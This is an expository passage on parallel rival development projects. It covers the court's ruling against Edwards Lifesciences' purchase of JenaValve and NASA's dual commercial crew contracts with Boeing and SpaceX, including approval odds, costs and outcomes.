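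The district court judged the merger by its effect on price, quality and the incentive to develop both valves. Edwards focused on the chance and speed of success. Edwards Lifesciences (2025) had told the FTC that buying JenaValve offered the best chance of bringing new treatments to market. At the hearing, it argued that JenaValve was short of money and staff and made valves at an enormous cost, while Edwards had thousands of engineers and had already brought a similar valve to market for another disease.

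The companies' economist also argued that the harm was too uncertain. On average, devices at Trilogy's stage have an 80.5 percent chance of approval and devices at J-Valve's stage have a 60.9 percent chance. If the outcomes are independent, as the economist assumed, there is a 49.1 percent chance that the FDA approves both. But Edwards would control the market if the FDA approved either valve, and the chance of at least one approval is 92.4 percent. The second valve therefore raises the chance that patients get a treatment by about 12 percentage points over Trilogy alone. The merger would have removed this gain only if Edwards had given up one of the valves too soon.

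There were signs that Edwards might favor one valve. Notes from an Edwards leadership meeting describe launching Trilogy first and then going ahead with J-Valve as the next generation. Edwards had not decided whether to continue Trilogy's larger sizes. Its economist calculated that J-Valve's larger sizes would still bring Edwards $76 million in extra profit if it owned both valves. Contreras replied that the important question was whether Edwards would pay to develop larger sizes for both valves or only one.

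Contreras accepted that Edwards had far greater resources but found that the companies hadn't shown that JenaValve could get such help only through this merger. JenaValve had sent another possible buyer, Boston Scientific, the same optimistic sales forecast that Edwards relied on, because it expected similar help from either company. A newcomer wouldn't solve the problem either, because approval takes eight and a half years on average and a new rival would probably not arrive until 2034.

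Contreras quoted both Muris and Thompson, who had disagreed about whether a merger of the only two research programs should be presumed illegal. He declined to rule on that question because the evidence about these two companies was enough. He also needed to find only a reasonable probability of harm, since a full hearing before the FTC was due to follow. The FTC announced that Edwards had given up the purchase, so the hearing never took place.

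Edwards kept J-Valve, so there were still two separate companies. At the time of the ruling, the FDA had asked for a further test and had not yet decided on Trilogy. Edwards had paused its J-Valve trial and expected approval no earlier than 2029.

Nobody knows whether Edwards would have brought Trilogy to more patients sooner than JenaValve will, or how long a race between the original startups would have lasted. In early 2024, JC Medical's parent could no longer afford to seek American approval and had told the company to close its American operations by the end of May unless it found a buyer or other funding. Edwards then bought JC Medical, which is partly why there was still a rivalry for the court to protect.

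### Boeing and SpaceX

NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and then had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. In September 2014 it gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion. Each company had to build a spacecraft, fly a test with astronauts aboard and then carry between two and six crews.

NASA wanted safe and dependable transport at a reasonable price, and a second spacecraft in case it had to ground one. People had been flying in capsules since 1961, so nobody doubted that the job was possible, and the uncertainty was about time, cost and safety. Each company was also sure of at least two crewed missions if NASA certified its spacecraft, so this was not a winner-take-all race. Song and Zhao's case for assigning a doubtful defense project to one firm therefore hardly applies here.

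Both companies built a capsule that returns by parachute, but they used different rockets, thrusters and software, so a fault in one company's spacecraft was unlikely to ground the other's. SpaceX started from a capsule that was already carrying cargo to the station, while Boeing designed a new one. Each company could watch the other's test flights, and NASA's engineers reviewed both designs in detail, so neither firm could easily hide a success or a serious failure.

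SpaceX flew its first astronauts in May 2020, began regular crew flights that November, and had launched eleven of those by August 2025. NASA added flights to the contract over time, and by 2022 it covered 14 missions and was worth about $4.9 billion.

Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed to reach the station on its first uncrewed test in December 2019 and succeeded on its second in May 2022. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the station for a planned stay of about eight days, but helium leaked and several thrusters failed on the way. NASA sent the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's guaranteed missions from six to four and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo.

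The second contract cost NASA less than these delays suggest, because the prices were fixed and NASA paid as Boeing reached agreed milestones. Boeing has recorded losses of more than $2 billion on the program. But NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep it in the program as a second supplier. The inspector general also estimated that a seat cost $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX, a difference of $140 million for a crew of four.

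To save Boeing's $4.2 billion by hiring SpaceX alone, NASA would have had to know in 2014 which company would succeed. Its selecting official then rated Boeing's proposal the strongest on technical merit and past performance, and some members of Congress had pressed the agency to choose a single company. If it had done so, it might well have chosen Boeing and kept buying Russian seats for years after 2020. If so, the contract NASA gained by hiring two companies was SpaceX's, which was worth $2.6 billion and provided the only regular American crew flights in the five years after 2020.

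NASA has gotten much less from Boeing's contract so far. SpaceX served as Boeing's backup in 2024, but Starliner has never had to back up SpaceX. Starliner would prove useful as insurance only if SpaceX's capsule were grounded while Starliner was fit to fly.

Nobody knows how SpaceX would have behaved without a rival. It might have charged more or taken longer, or it might have finished sooner with some of the money NASA paid Boeing. Without competition, Boeing might have received more of NASA's attention and still made the same mistakes. NASA's experience supports hiring two companies when the buyer can't tell which will succeed, but it is a single case, and its lesson would be very different if both capsules had worked on time or if neither had.
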